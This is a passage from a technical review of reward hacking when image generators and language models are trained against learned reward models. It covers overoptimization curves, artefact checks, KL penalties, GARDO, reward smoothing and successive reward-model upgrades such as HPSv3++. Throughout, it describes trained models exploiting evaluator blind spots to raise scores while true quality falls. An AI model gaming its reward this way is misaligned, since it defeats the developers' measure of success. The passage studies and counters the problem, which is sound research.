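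A larger reward model lowered b and left a almost unchanged. If b drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves to about d = 4.5 and rises to 1.79, but the curve still falls after it. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the safe distance must therefore depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

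Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores two points above average will typically be one point better than average, so raising the score still improves quality, but at half the rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model may learn from its data to favor longer answers and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

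One of their results counts against a simple argument for constantly upgrading reward models. They trained language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one started higher and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the evaluator sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a rule.

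*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits language models that learn directly from preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. A search found no such fit for image generators. One obstacle is that nobody can compute the KL divergence of a diffusion model's finished images exactly, so developers use an upper bound, the sum of the divergences of the individual denoising steps. Image studies do show the curve's general shape, as in the FLUX.2-dev runs of Ban and colleagues.

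### What each reward did to the pictures

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of different evaluators on one generator. They used Janus-Pro, which composes an image from a sequence of coded pieces, much as a language model composes text, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each training run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

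- HPSv2, the preference model from 2023
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and the detector together

Training against HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but objects became less accurate and ended up in the wrong places. Shortly after step 1,200, the smaller model's scores on the other metrics began to collapse. The detector and ORM led to plainer scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Training on each reward raised that reward's score but usually lowered scores of a different type, with the detector reducing aesthetic quality and HPSv2 reducing accuracy in composition.

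Some faults appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets were bent, people had duplicated limbs, and one human body was merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards had not discouraged such images, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair sharing a prompt, in which only one image had such an artefact. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The LAION aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, so it tended to score the damaged image higher. ImageReward did best among the existing evaluators, at 68%.

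The detector and ORM mostly failed in another way, by missing most of the artefacts. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. They were correct in about three-quarters of the remaining pairs, so they seldom rewarded an artefact.

This helps explain why combining HPSv2 with the detector was only a partial fix. The combined reward gave steadier gains across the metrics, but the images were still oversaturated. When the detector scores two images equally, the ranking depends on HPSv2 alone, which is close to chance at judging artefacts. Combining evaluators can cancel out errors they don't share, but it can't penalise a fault that none of them detects.

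### Adding a check for artefacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, is a VLM with a carefully worded question. They started by asking whether the image contained unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure then collected images that the VLM had misjudged, proposed reasons for the mistakes, rewrote the question and kept the versions that worked best. One resulting version includes instructions to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate surrealism. The reward is the probability of the answer "no" relative to "yes". The procedure used about 200 labelled images and did not change the VLM's parameters.

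ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs, but this figure would overstate its accuracy if any of those pairs were also among its training images. The next table shows the effect of adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards in training. Each value is the change, in points out of 100, from the untrained generator's score on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that call for world knowledge. T2I-R1 is an existing combination of four evaluators, including the three above.

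| Training reward | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | +8.0 | +10.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| Detector | +5.1 | +10.4 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| ORM | +9.2 | +11.8 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| HPSv2 and detector | +10.0 | +12.3 | +4.8 | +5.4 |
| T2I-R1 | +11.3 | +12.6 | +4.7 | +6.7 |

ArtifactReward improved every result, mostly by increasing realism. For the 7B model trained on HPSv2, realism rose from 47 to 66, while the aesthetic score fell from 65 to 58. GPT-4o, another automated judge, gave all these scores, so people might rank the images differently.

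By the stricter definition, only one of the ten runs without ArtifactReward showed reward hacking. In that run, the 7B model was trained on HPSv2 alone and ended below its starting score. Every reward also helped the 7B model less than the 1B model, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found in language models. This gives developers a reason to upgrade even if stronger generators are no better at exploiting a reward's errors, because a reward that improves a weak generator can be too crude to improve a strong one.

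ArtifactReward upgrades the evaluator by adding a judgement that the old one could not make. The upgrade required few resources, but someone first had to notice the bent rackets. The next three methods leave the main evaluator unchanged.

### Holding the generator near its starting point

The oldest of the three is the KL penalty, which subtracts a charge for moving away from the original generator, called the reference model:

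objective = reward − β · KL divergence from the reference model

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached its optimum, each image's new probability would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Suppose the generator spoils one image in a thousand, and those images score 0.7 above all the others. With β = 0.1, training would make a spoiled image about 1,100 times more likely relative to the rest, and spoiled images would make up 52% of the output. With β = 0.2, a spoiled image would become only about 33 times more likely, and spoiled images would make up about 3%.

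The formula is the same when the rare images really are better, so a penalty strong enough to hold back the spoiled pattern will also hold back a rare improvement with the same score advantage.

He and colleagues measured this trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it for 2,000 steps with GenEval's detector as the reward, then scored images for 200 other prompts with evaluators that were not used as the reward. The diversity figure measures how much images for the same prompt differ. The last row shows GARDO, their method, which is explained below.

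| Training | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63% | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty | 81% | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the generator reached 95% on GenEval, but its images had noise and blurred backgrounds and the other scores fell. With a KL penalty, those scores ended slightly above their starting values, but GenEval accuracy was 14 points lower than without it. The run with the KL penalty also left out the division by the group's standard deviation, which, as the first section explained, magnifies tiny differences in score. That change explains little of the difference in the other scores, since leaving out the division without adding a penalty raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

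It is still unclear whether the penalty produces a better generator or only slows the same changes. Gao and colleagues found that, in their language models, the true reward at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in a further experiment with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a KL penalty and GenEval as the reward. After 400 steps, GenEval accuracy was 72% and HPSv3 was 11.51, above its starting value. Between steps 400 and 1,200, accuracy rose to 90%, but HPSv3 fell to 10.04 and PickScore fell from 22.54 to 21.96, below its starting value. The KL penalty did not prevent the decline when training continued for long enough.

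Choosing β also takes considerable work. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the same value leads to widely different results on different architectures, so a team that changes its generator may have to search for β again, even if it keeps the same evaluator.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO is based on the observation that a penalty is needed only where the score is wrong. To find those images, it compares the main reward with two other reward models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that scores lower under each evaluator. If an image scores higher than 90% of the batch on GenEval's reward but only 30% and 20% on the other two, its suspicion score is 0.90 minus their average of 0.25, or 0.65. At the start of training, the KL penalty applies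 only to the most suspicious 10% of images. This percentage then rises or falls slightly as the average suspicion changes.

GARDO also updates the reference model during training. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the generator improves, until it outweighs the reward. GARDO therefore replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator after at most 100 updates, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. A third component encourages variety by multiplying the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so a good image that resembles the others is rewarded less.

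The combination matched the GenEval accuracy of training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. It also let the generator learn to do things the starting model could barely do. After training on counts from one to nine, the generator drew exactly ten objects in 38% of attempts, compared with 28% without a penalty and 1% before training. The variety component helped, since the final HPSv3 score was 9.27 with it and 8.61 without it.

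GARDO's protection is incomplete. HPSv3 and PickScore scores both finished slightly below their starting values, whereas scores from the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward finished above theirs. GARDO uses these last two models to select which images to penalise. Training therefore spares images that they score well, so their scores are not independent evidence of the result, and He and colleagues report no human ratings that could settle the disagreement.

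The protection weakened with longer training. In a separate run with text accuracy as the reward, accuracy rose from 92% at 600 steps to 96% at 1,400, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval accuracy from 65% to 60%. These losses are small, but a moving reference doesn't limit how far the generator can eventually drift, and the gate can only catch errors that the two auxiliary models do not share. On Hong and colleagues' artefact pairs, those two models were right 42% and 68% of the time. Like the main evaluator, they can also go out of date.

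### Smoothing the reward

Some training methods use the reward model's gradient instead of trial and error. Because a reward model is a neural network, a developer can calculate how each small change to an image would alter its score, and use this gradient to adjust the generator. Attackers use the same calculation to fool image classifiers with changes too small to see. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking by these methods works in much the same way, with the generator finding narrow peaks where a tiny change to the image greatly raises the score.

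The RSA-FT method replaces an image's score with the lowest score in its immediate neighbourhood. Suppose that one image scores 0.9 but a slight change to its pixels could lower that to 0.3, while another scores 0.8 and nothing close to it scores below 0.75. Ordinary training favours the first image, but RSA-FT favours the second because its lowest nearby score is higher. In practice, RSA-FT shifts the finished image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest and computes the gradient from there. It does the same to the generator's parameters, and it doesn't require retraining the reward model.

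Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2 and tracked how steep the reward was around the generated images. Steepness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, both used as proxies for human preference. These correlations do not establish that one caused the other, because the measurements come from the course of training and the correlations could arise simply from steepness rising and the other scores falling over time.

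The results of training are better evidence. With AlignProp, one of the gradient-based methods, training on HPSv2 lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, PickScore rose to 21.53. The HPSv2 score rose too, from 24.9 to 32.0, so here the protection did not come at the expense of the training reward. (Another table in the paper puts the PickScore of the unprotected run at 20.35, which doesn't change the picture.)

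Gains were much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger generator. Its PickScore was 22.40 before training and 22.37 or 22.33 after, depending on the method. With flattening, both methods scored 22.41, about the same as the untrained model. ImageReward, however, rose from 1.12 to 1.17 and 1.21. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but describe that study as too small for definite conclusions.

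RSA-FT needs a reward with a usable gradient, so it can't use a count of detected objects or the number of wrong letters on a sign. It is also not yet an option for Flow-GRPO, because GRPO comes from the PPO family of algorithms and Kim and Sim leave extending RSA-FT to PPO for future work.

Flattening also has a more basic limit, because it removes narrow peaks but many of an evaluator's errors are broad. If HPSv2 overrates saturated colours in general, then images similar to an oversaturated one will also have inflated scores, and even the lowest of those scores will be too high.

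### How long a fixed evaluator can last

All three methods change how the generator responds to the score, but none gives the main evaluator information it lacks. If HPSv2 cannot distinguish a bent tennis racket from a straight one, a KL penalty keeps the generator drawing bent rackets about as often as it originally did. A reward such as ArtifactReward is needed to train it to draw fewer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward.

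This evidence suggests that the methods postpone the need for a better evaluator, which is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants better lettering from one generator can train until the other scores begin to fall, then stop without upgrading the evaluator. An upgrade becomes necessary when the developer wants more improvement than the evaluator can support, or starts from a stronger generator that has less to gain from that evaluator.

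Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of how much replacing the reward model could help. Suppose that developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is higher than with a single reward model by b · d · ln k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, training against a single reward model has lost all its gains in true reward by d = 7.4. At that distance, replacing the reward model once, halfway through, would leave a true reward of about 2.6, and using four reward models in succession would leave about 5.1.

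Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become very short. Replacing the evaluator also would not recover the gains lost to random noise in the scores. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluator and a generator that adapt to each other can develop shared blind spots. However, they also attribute part of the problem in image generation to reward models that stay fixed while the generator changes, and they cite JarvisEvo, a system designed to avoid this. It is not known how much replacing the evaluator would help image generators. Neither He and colleagues nor Kim and Sim compared their restrained generators with one whose main evaluator had been updated.

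## Upgrading a reward model between training runs

The simplest time to upgrade a reward model is between training runs. A developer finishes one run, improves the reward model, and uses it as a fixed evaluator in the next run. The developer can rebuild it on a stronger base model (the pretrained network from which its training starts), which may pick up details that the old one missed. The developer can also collect preference pairs from newer generators, which extends coverage, or add inputs, such as the stage of training that an image comes from. Most published upgrades combine several of these changes, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

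### From ImageReward to HPSv3

When Xu and colleagues built ImageReward, they varied both the base model and the amount of training data. With CLIP as the base model and preference pairs for about 8,000 prompts, the reward model was right on 63.0% of test pairs. With BLIP, another network that relates images to text, it needed only 1,000 prompts, about an eighth as many, to reach about the same accuracy (63.1%), and it reached 65.1% with 8,000.

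PickScore and HPSv2, also from 2023, kept CLIP and relied on larger datasets. PickScore's dataset has about 584,000 pairs and HPSv2's has about 798,000, compared with 137,000 in ImageReward's.

HPSv3, released in August 2025, changed both the base model and the data. To build its dataset, HPDv3, Ma and colleagues ran newer generators on the 103,700 prompts from HPDv2. They also collected 57,759 high-quality photographs, had VLMs write captions for them, and gave the captions to generators, so that annotators could compare photographs with generated images of the same subject. Finally, they added 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users pick a favourite from four images.

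Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for the Midjourney images. Of these pairs, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those where annotators agreed enough to give more than 95% confidence in the label. This removes many labelling mistakes but also close calls, which are common when a reward model ranks several images from one generator. They chose the photographs by keeping the top 10% in each category as scored by the LAION aesthetic predictor, so an older evaluator influenced the data for the new one.

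HPSv3 also handles doubtful labels differently. It gives each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single score, and the curve is wider when the score is less certain. Suppose two images have average scores of 3 and 1. The ordinary formula gives the first an 88% chance of winning. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2, the chance drops to about 73%. A label that favours the second image then produces a training loss of about 1.3 instead of 2.1, so one wrong label changes the model less. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 70.6% to 72.8% on PickScore's test pairs.

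Most of HPSv3's improvement on newer images came from combining the new base model with the new pairs. In the earlier comparisons on HPDv3, neither change achieved much alone.

### Larger base models

Some developers upgrade only the base model. The reward in *PromptEcho* comes directly from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, so a developer can swap in a stronger one without collecting new labels or retraining anything.

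ByteDance Seed's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of upgrade for a commercial generator. The developers replaced the CLIP reward models used for Seedream 2.0 with VLMs. They tried sizes from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters and found that larger reward models judged images better. The reward is the probability that the VLM answers "Yes" to an instruction phrased as a question.

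*RewardDance* (2025) measures how a larger reward model affects the generator. Enlarging the reward model from 8 to 26 billion parameters raised Seedream 3.0's alignment score by 3.2 points, from 81.6 to 84.8. A smaller version of the generator, with about a fifth as many parameters, gained only 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3. Hong and colleagues found that the same rewards helped a large generator less than a small one. Both results suggest that strong generators need better evaluators, but each study compared only two generators.

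*RewardDance* also tests new inputs. Giving the reward model a reference image for comparison raised Seedream's score from 81.0 to 81.6 and FLUX.1-dev's from 71.6 to 73.0. Seedream's gain is smaller than its gain from the larger base model.

### Pairs from one strong generator

HPSv3++, the 2026 successor to HPSv3, uses a new base model, new inputs and a new dataset of image pairs called HPDv3++. Many preference datasets pair images from different generators, but during reinforcement learning a reward model compares several images from the same generator. For HPDv3++, the researchers therefore used a single strong generator, Qwen-Image, to make six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. They included more prompts about sport, human activity and lettering than earlier datasets did.

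Annotators chose the best and worst of the six images twice, once for faithfulness to the prompt and once for aesthetic quality, which included correct anatomy and plausible physics. Each time, the best and worst images formed a preference pair. If annotators couldn't tell the images apart on one criterion, the researchers dropped that group for that criterion.

Pairs made from the best and worst of six images are the right kind of comparison, but they are easier to rank than typical pairs. If quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of six images differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while two random images differ by about 1.1. A reward model that does well on best-and-worst pairs can still misorder the images in the middle of a group, whose scores also affect training.

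In the automatic filter described earlier, Qwen3-VL-32B was the VLM judge that voted alongside HPSv3. It belongs to the same family as Qwen3-VL-8B, the new base model of HPSv3++. The labels that passed the filter could therefore favour HPSv3++ as well as HPSv3.

### Limiting what the reward model forgets

A network that trains only on new pairs can lose what it learned from old ones. To limit this, *HPSv3++* uses orthogonal gradient descent. At each step, the method computes one gradient from a batch of new pairs and another, the reference gradient, from a batch of old pairs. Each gradient points in the direction that raises its batch's loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

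Take a reward model with only two parameters, a new gradient of (1, 1) and a reference gradient of (−1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, following the new gradient lowers both parameters by 0.1. This reduces the loss on the new pairs by about 0.2 but raises the loss on the old pairs by about 0.1. The conflict is visible in the dot product of the two gradients, which is 1 · (−1) + 1 · 0 = −1. When this number is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the new gradient:

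projected = new − (new · reference / |reference|²) × reference

In the example, this gives (1, 1) − (−1) × (−1, 0) = (0, 1). A step of the same size now changes only the second parameter and lowers the loss on the new pairs by about 0.1. The model learns the new pairs more slowly, but its loss on the old pairs doesn't change. If the dot product is positive, the two gradients are compatible, and the method uses the gradient from the new pairs as it is.

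This protection holds only for small steps and for the particular batch of old pairs. After this first stage of training, accuracy on HPDv3 had fallen only slightly, from 77.6% to 76.5%, while accuracy on the Qwen-Image pairs had risen by 7.5 points for aesthetics and 12.4 for faithfulness. The projection may not be the reason the drop was so small, however. The published ablations, which test the method with parts changed or removed, don't include a version that simply mixed old and new pairs.

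### The generator's strength and training stage as inputs

The second stage of training adds two inputs to the reward model. One is an estimate of the generator's capability, which a small network called the capability encoder computes from the images. The other is a number the developer supplies to show how far the generator's reinforcement learning has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The reward model uses both values to scale and shift the features inside the part that produces the score. It needs these inputs because a flaw too small to matter in a weak generator's images might be the main difference between a strong generator's images.

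The training data for this part consisted of about 54,000 groups of unlabeled images. Most came from running Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image on the same 11,914 prompts. The rest came from SDXL and FLUX.1-dev at six points during reinforcement learning. The large networks that process images and text stayed frozen, and training changed only the capability encoder, the scoring part and the layers that connect vision to language.

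The loss has several terms, one of which rewards the model directly for spreading its scores within a group:

spread loss = −log(1 + standard deviation of the group's scores)

If the standard deviation grows from 1 to 2, this term falls from −0.69 to −1.10, whether or not the model ranks the images correctly. Other terms are meant to keep the ranking sensible. One uses labelled pairs, and another compares images from different generators, apparently treating the stronger generator's image as the winner.

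Another term in the loss sets a target for the spread of 1.0 + 0.4t times its value after the first stage, where t is the progress of reinforcement learning. The spread should therefore be 1.4 times its first-stage value at the end of training. The paper reports that it reaches about that level for SDXL and Qwen-Image. This shows only that the model learned to meet the target it was trained on, though the paper presents it as confirmation that the model adapts its sensitivity.

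Spreading the scores more widely may not affect the generator's training, because group advantages do not depend on the overall spread. The new inputs can help only if they also change how the images rank or the relative distances between their scores.

### Which part of the upgrade improved accuracy?

The next table gives the share of pairs on which each version agrees with the human label. The aesthetics and faithfulness columns use Qwen-Image pairs from HPDv3++.

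| Version | HPDv3 | Aesthetics | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| Both stages, encoder pretrained and frozen | 77.8% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| Both stages, encoder pretrained and trainable | 81.8% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
| Both stages, encoder trained from scratch | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

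Moving HPSv3 to the newer VLM barely changed its accuracy on HPDv3 and seems to have lowered it on Qwen-Image. The filter probably exaggerates this drop, because it used the original HPSv3, but not the version on the newer VLM, to help decide which labels to keep. Even so, these results give no evidence that a newer base model alone improves a reward model.

The largest gains came in the second stage, but the ablations cast doubt on the paper's explanation for them. The pretrained encoder had learned to recognise which generator made an image. With that encoder frozen, so that it still supplied this information, accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 1.3 points over the first stage. The full gain appeared only with an encoder that started from random values and could learn whatever lowered the loss. Knowing the generator therefore seems to contribute little. No ablation removes the spread loss or the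 training-stage input, so their effects are unknown.

The gain of 10.2 points on HPDv3 may come from the comparisons between generators. If the reward model learns in training that images from strong generators usually win, it will do better on test pairs whose images come from different generators. That would be useful for ranking generators, but not for reinforcement learning, where every image in a group comes from the same generator.

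This cannot explain the gains on pairs made only by Qwen-Image. Faithfulness accuracy rose by 8.3 points, nearly twice as much as aesthetic accuracy. Yet the paper's text and training data table list 111,650 aesthetic pairs as the labelled data for the second stage, with no labels for faithfulness. The paper doesn't explain how the model learned to judge faithfulness better from them. A figure caption lists HPDv3 as the labelled data instead. If the caption is right, training on HPDv3 would explain much of the improvement on HPDv3's test pairs, but not the improvement in faithfulness on Qwen-Image.

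HPSv3++ was slightly less accurate than HPSv3 on older images. It scored 66.0% on ImageReward's test pairs, compared with 66.8% for HPSv3. On PickScore's pairs it scored 70.5%, while HPSv3 scored 72.2% in the new paper's tests and 72.8% in those of Ma and colleagues. HPSv3++ improved on two other benchmarks, by 5.5 points on GenAI-Bench and by about a point on MJ-Bench. The paper gives no result for HPDv2, the dataset used to train earlier versions in the series. On accuracy alone, a developer still training an older generator would therefore have little reason to switch.

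### Training generators with HPSv3++

A better test of a reward model is the quality of the generators trained with it. Three generators were each trained with Flow-GRPO for 500 steps, once with HPSv3 and once with HPSv3++, and their GenEval scores were measured every 100 steps.

| Generator | Start | Best with HPSv3 | End with HPSv3 | Best with HPSv3++ | End with HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
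| Qwen-Image | 94.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87.0% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| SDXL | 86.9% | 87.1% | 80.3% | 87.3% | 83.1% |

These figures come from 500 sampled prompts. They are far higher than the same generators' scores on the standard benchmark, so they are comparable only with one another.

The clearest difference is on FLUX.1-dev. With HPSv3, its score peaked at step 200 and ended below the starting value, a pattern typical of reward hacking. The score peaked later with HPSv3++, at step 400, and then declined only slightly. On SDXL, the upgrade slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The difference on Qwen-Image is too small to mean much, because with one image for each of 500 prompts, a score this high would typically vary by about 0.8 points by chance.

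CLIPScore, the CLIP-based measure of prompt-matching, favours the older reward model. On Qwen-Image, it fell from 0.281 to 0.276 with HPSv3 and to 0.261 with HPSv3++. On FLUX.1-dev, it fell from 0.271 to 0.263 and 0.246. CLIPScore is a crude measure, but a reward model that judges faithfulness much better should not have produced the larger fall. (SDXL's starting values for CLIPScore and two other metrics are identical to Qwen-Image's, which looks like a copying error.)

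In a study with 100 prompts and 12 annotators, people preferred images from the Qwen-Image version trained with the upgraded reward model, HPSv3++, over those from the version trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. Even if each prompt counts as only one independent judgement, the standard error is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the result. The paper illustrates the comparison with images from step 300, where the GenEval score with HPSv3++ was highest. It also reports a less obvious visual difference under gentler training settings, closer to those of the original Flow-GRPO.

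The human study is the best evidence that the complete upgrade helped, but it covers only one generator, Qwen-Image, which also made the labelled images. A developer with a different generator might see a smaller benefit. The paper lists this reliance on one generator as a limitation and says that generators can still exploit the new reward model, for example through subtle structural errors and repetitive patterns.

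### Alternating rounds at ByteDance

HPSv3++ is a single upgrade. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on its Chinese-English image generator, describes a repeating cycle:

1. The developers train the generator against the current reward models.
2. Annotators compare images from the improved generator, and the developers train a new reward model that takes its bad cases into account.
3. The developers train the generator further against the new reward model, then repeat the cycle.

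Each round's new labels cover the kinds of image that the last round of training made common, including any that exploited the old reward model. Annotators also compare images across several versions of the generator and different models, so the new reward model trains on older and weaker images as well as current ones.

ByteDance trained separate CLIP reward models for faithfulness, aesthetics and lettering, and used the lettering model only for prompts that asked for text. For a later component that sharpens images, the developers needed a reward model for fine texture. They randomly damaged copies of highly detailed images, so they knew which image in each pair was better without asking annotators. This method works only for faults that developers can produce on purpose.

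The Seedream 2.0 report claims that upgrading the reward models between training runs raises the limit of what training can achieve, and is more stable and easier to control than updating them continuously. It gives no numbers for either claim and doesn't say how many rounds the developers ran. Its reward curves rise steadily, but that does not rule out reward hacking. The Seedream 3.0 report says its post-training stages are similar to those of version 2.0 and focuses on larger reward models, but it doesn't describe what changed from round to round.

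### Repeated retraining in language models

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of repeated rounds by running four on a language model with 410 million parameters. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaced human annotators. In each round, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A small reward model learned from those labels, and the language model then trained against the small one.

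After one round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and the gains shrank after the third for most versions of the method. A small amount of reward hacking remained after the fourth round, regardless of how the researchers arranged the rounds.

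Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns. If the benefit of k successive reward models grows with ln k, the second adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The formula matches Wolf and colleagues' method only loosely, because it assumes that each round continues from the last, and in the best version of their method the rounds did not.

Training each reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest labels, or an equally small sample from all rounds, gave less improvement but was still far better than a single round. In those two versions, the fourth reward model trained on no more labels than the first, so the gain over a single round must have come from more relevant labels. Pooling probably did better still because it used more data.

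The first reward model in these rounds learned from only about 1,000 comparisons, half the rough minimum that Gao and colleagues had found. Image reward models learn from hundreds of thousands of pairs, so additional rounds might help them less than they did here.

Wolf and colleagues also varied where the language model started each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, flawed behavior learned in early rounds persisted, and the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model could not easily correct a language model that had already learned to exploit an earlier reward model. Seedream 2.0's cycle appears to continue from the improved generator, which was the riskier option in these experiments, although restarting discards useful learning along with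 the flawed behavior.

### Reusing old labels

Upgrading a reward model may not always require a new round of labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on its original pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current language model is likely to produce. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that pair's weight is 6.

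The argument for this method applies to any fixed evaluator. A reward model of limited size cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training makes it as accurate as possible on the examples it sees. The best compromise for the original generator's outputs is generally not the best for the improved generator's. Even unlimited labels on the original outputs wouldn't remove this mismatch. It would disappear if the reward model were flexible enough to match human preferences exactly, because one set of parameters would be best for both generators. Building the reward model on a stronger base model can therefore reduce how often developers need new preference pairs, as long as the old ones contain the relevant information.

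After ordinary training, a language model with 1 billion parameters wrote summaries that a large reward model scored above the reference summaries in 62.9% of cases. This win rate was 71.4% after two stages of the new method and 73.6% after three. The third stage added less than the second in all six combinations of model and task, and in one of them the win rate fell slightly.

Much of this gain came from resetting the reference model for the KL penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues also did at each stage so that the language model could move further from its starting point. In a separate single run, ordinary training reached 59.6%, resetting the reference alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The weights also varied little in practice, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep extreme values from dominating.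 Even a pair that had become 10⁴³ times less likely kept about 90% of its weight. The result supports the moving reference model in GARDO at least as much as it supports retraining the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues got a lower final reward when they retrained the reward model after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples than when they retrained it after every 100,000. They suspect the cause is the value function, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect and has to start again whenever the reward model changes. Flow-GRPO has no such network, so image generators trained with it might tolerate more frequent retraining.

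Shorter rounds are practical only if each update takes little compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language-model method that freezes most of the reward model and updates only its scoring head and a cross-attention component, so the reward model can use feedback from the model being trained. The second stage of HPSv3++ saves compute in a similar way. Such partial updates can change how a reward model weighs what its base model detects, but a base model that cannot detect a bent racket would still have to be replaced.

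## What each upgrade costs

Training the new reward model can be the cheapest part of an upgrade. The first training stage of HPSv3++ took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs, while labelling its image pairs probably took people thousands of hours. Developers also pay to check the labels, run the reward model alongside the generator, and retune and retrain the generator. After the upgrade, they can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

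### What the label counts measure

The published size of a preference dataset is a poor measure of the work behind it, because different datasets count different things. The table's figures for ImageReward come from Xu and colleagues, those for Pick-a-Pic (the dataset behind PickScore), HPDv2 and HPDv3 from Ma and colleagues, and those for HPDv3++ from *HPSv3++*. The last row is the total that Arena (2026) gave for text-to-image votes in January 2026.

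| Dataset | Published count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs | Pairs derived from rankings of 4 to 9 images for each of 8,878 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic | 584,000 pairs | Users' choices between two images |
| HPDv2 | 798,000 choices | Choices between two images, with about 10 annotators per image |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million pairs | Pairs with high-confidence labels, from 9 to 19 annotators each or from Midjourney users' own picks |
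| HPDv3++ | 212,000 pairs | Best and worst of six images on one criterion, after filtering |
| Arena | 4,269,684 votes | Visitors' votes on images from two generators |

ImageReward got all its pairs from 8,878 rankings, because ranking four images yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36. In HPDv3, by contrast, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. The HPSv3 training data includes 652,000 of these pairs, which took at least 5.9 million judgements.

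This repetition makes the labels more reliable. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of nine is right about 90% of the time, at nine times the price. Ma and colleagues also screened annotators. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and each candidate had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time, but someone who matched the artists on 80% of all pairs would still fail more than a third of the time.

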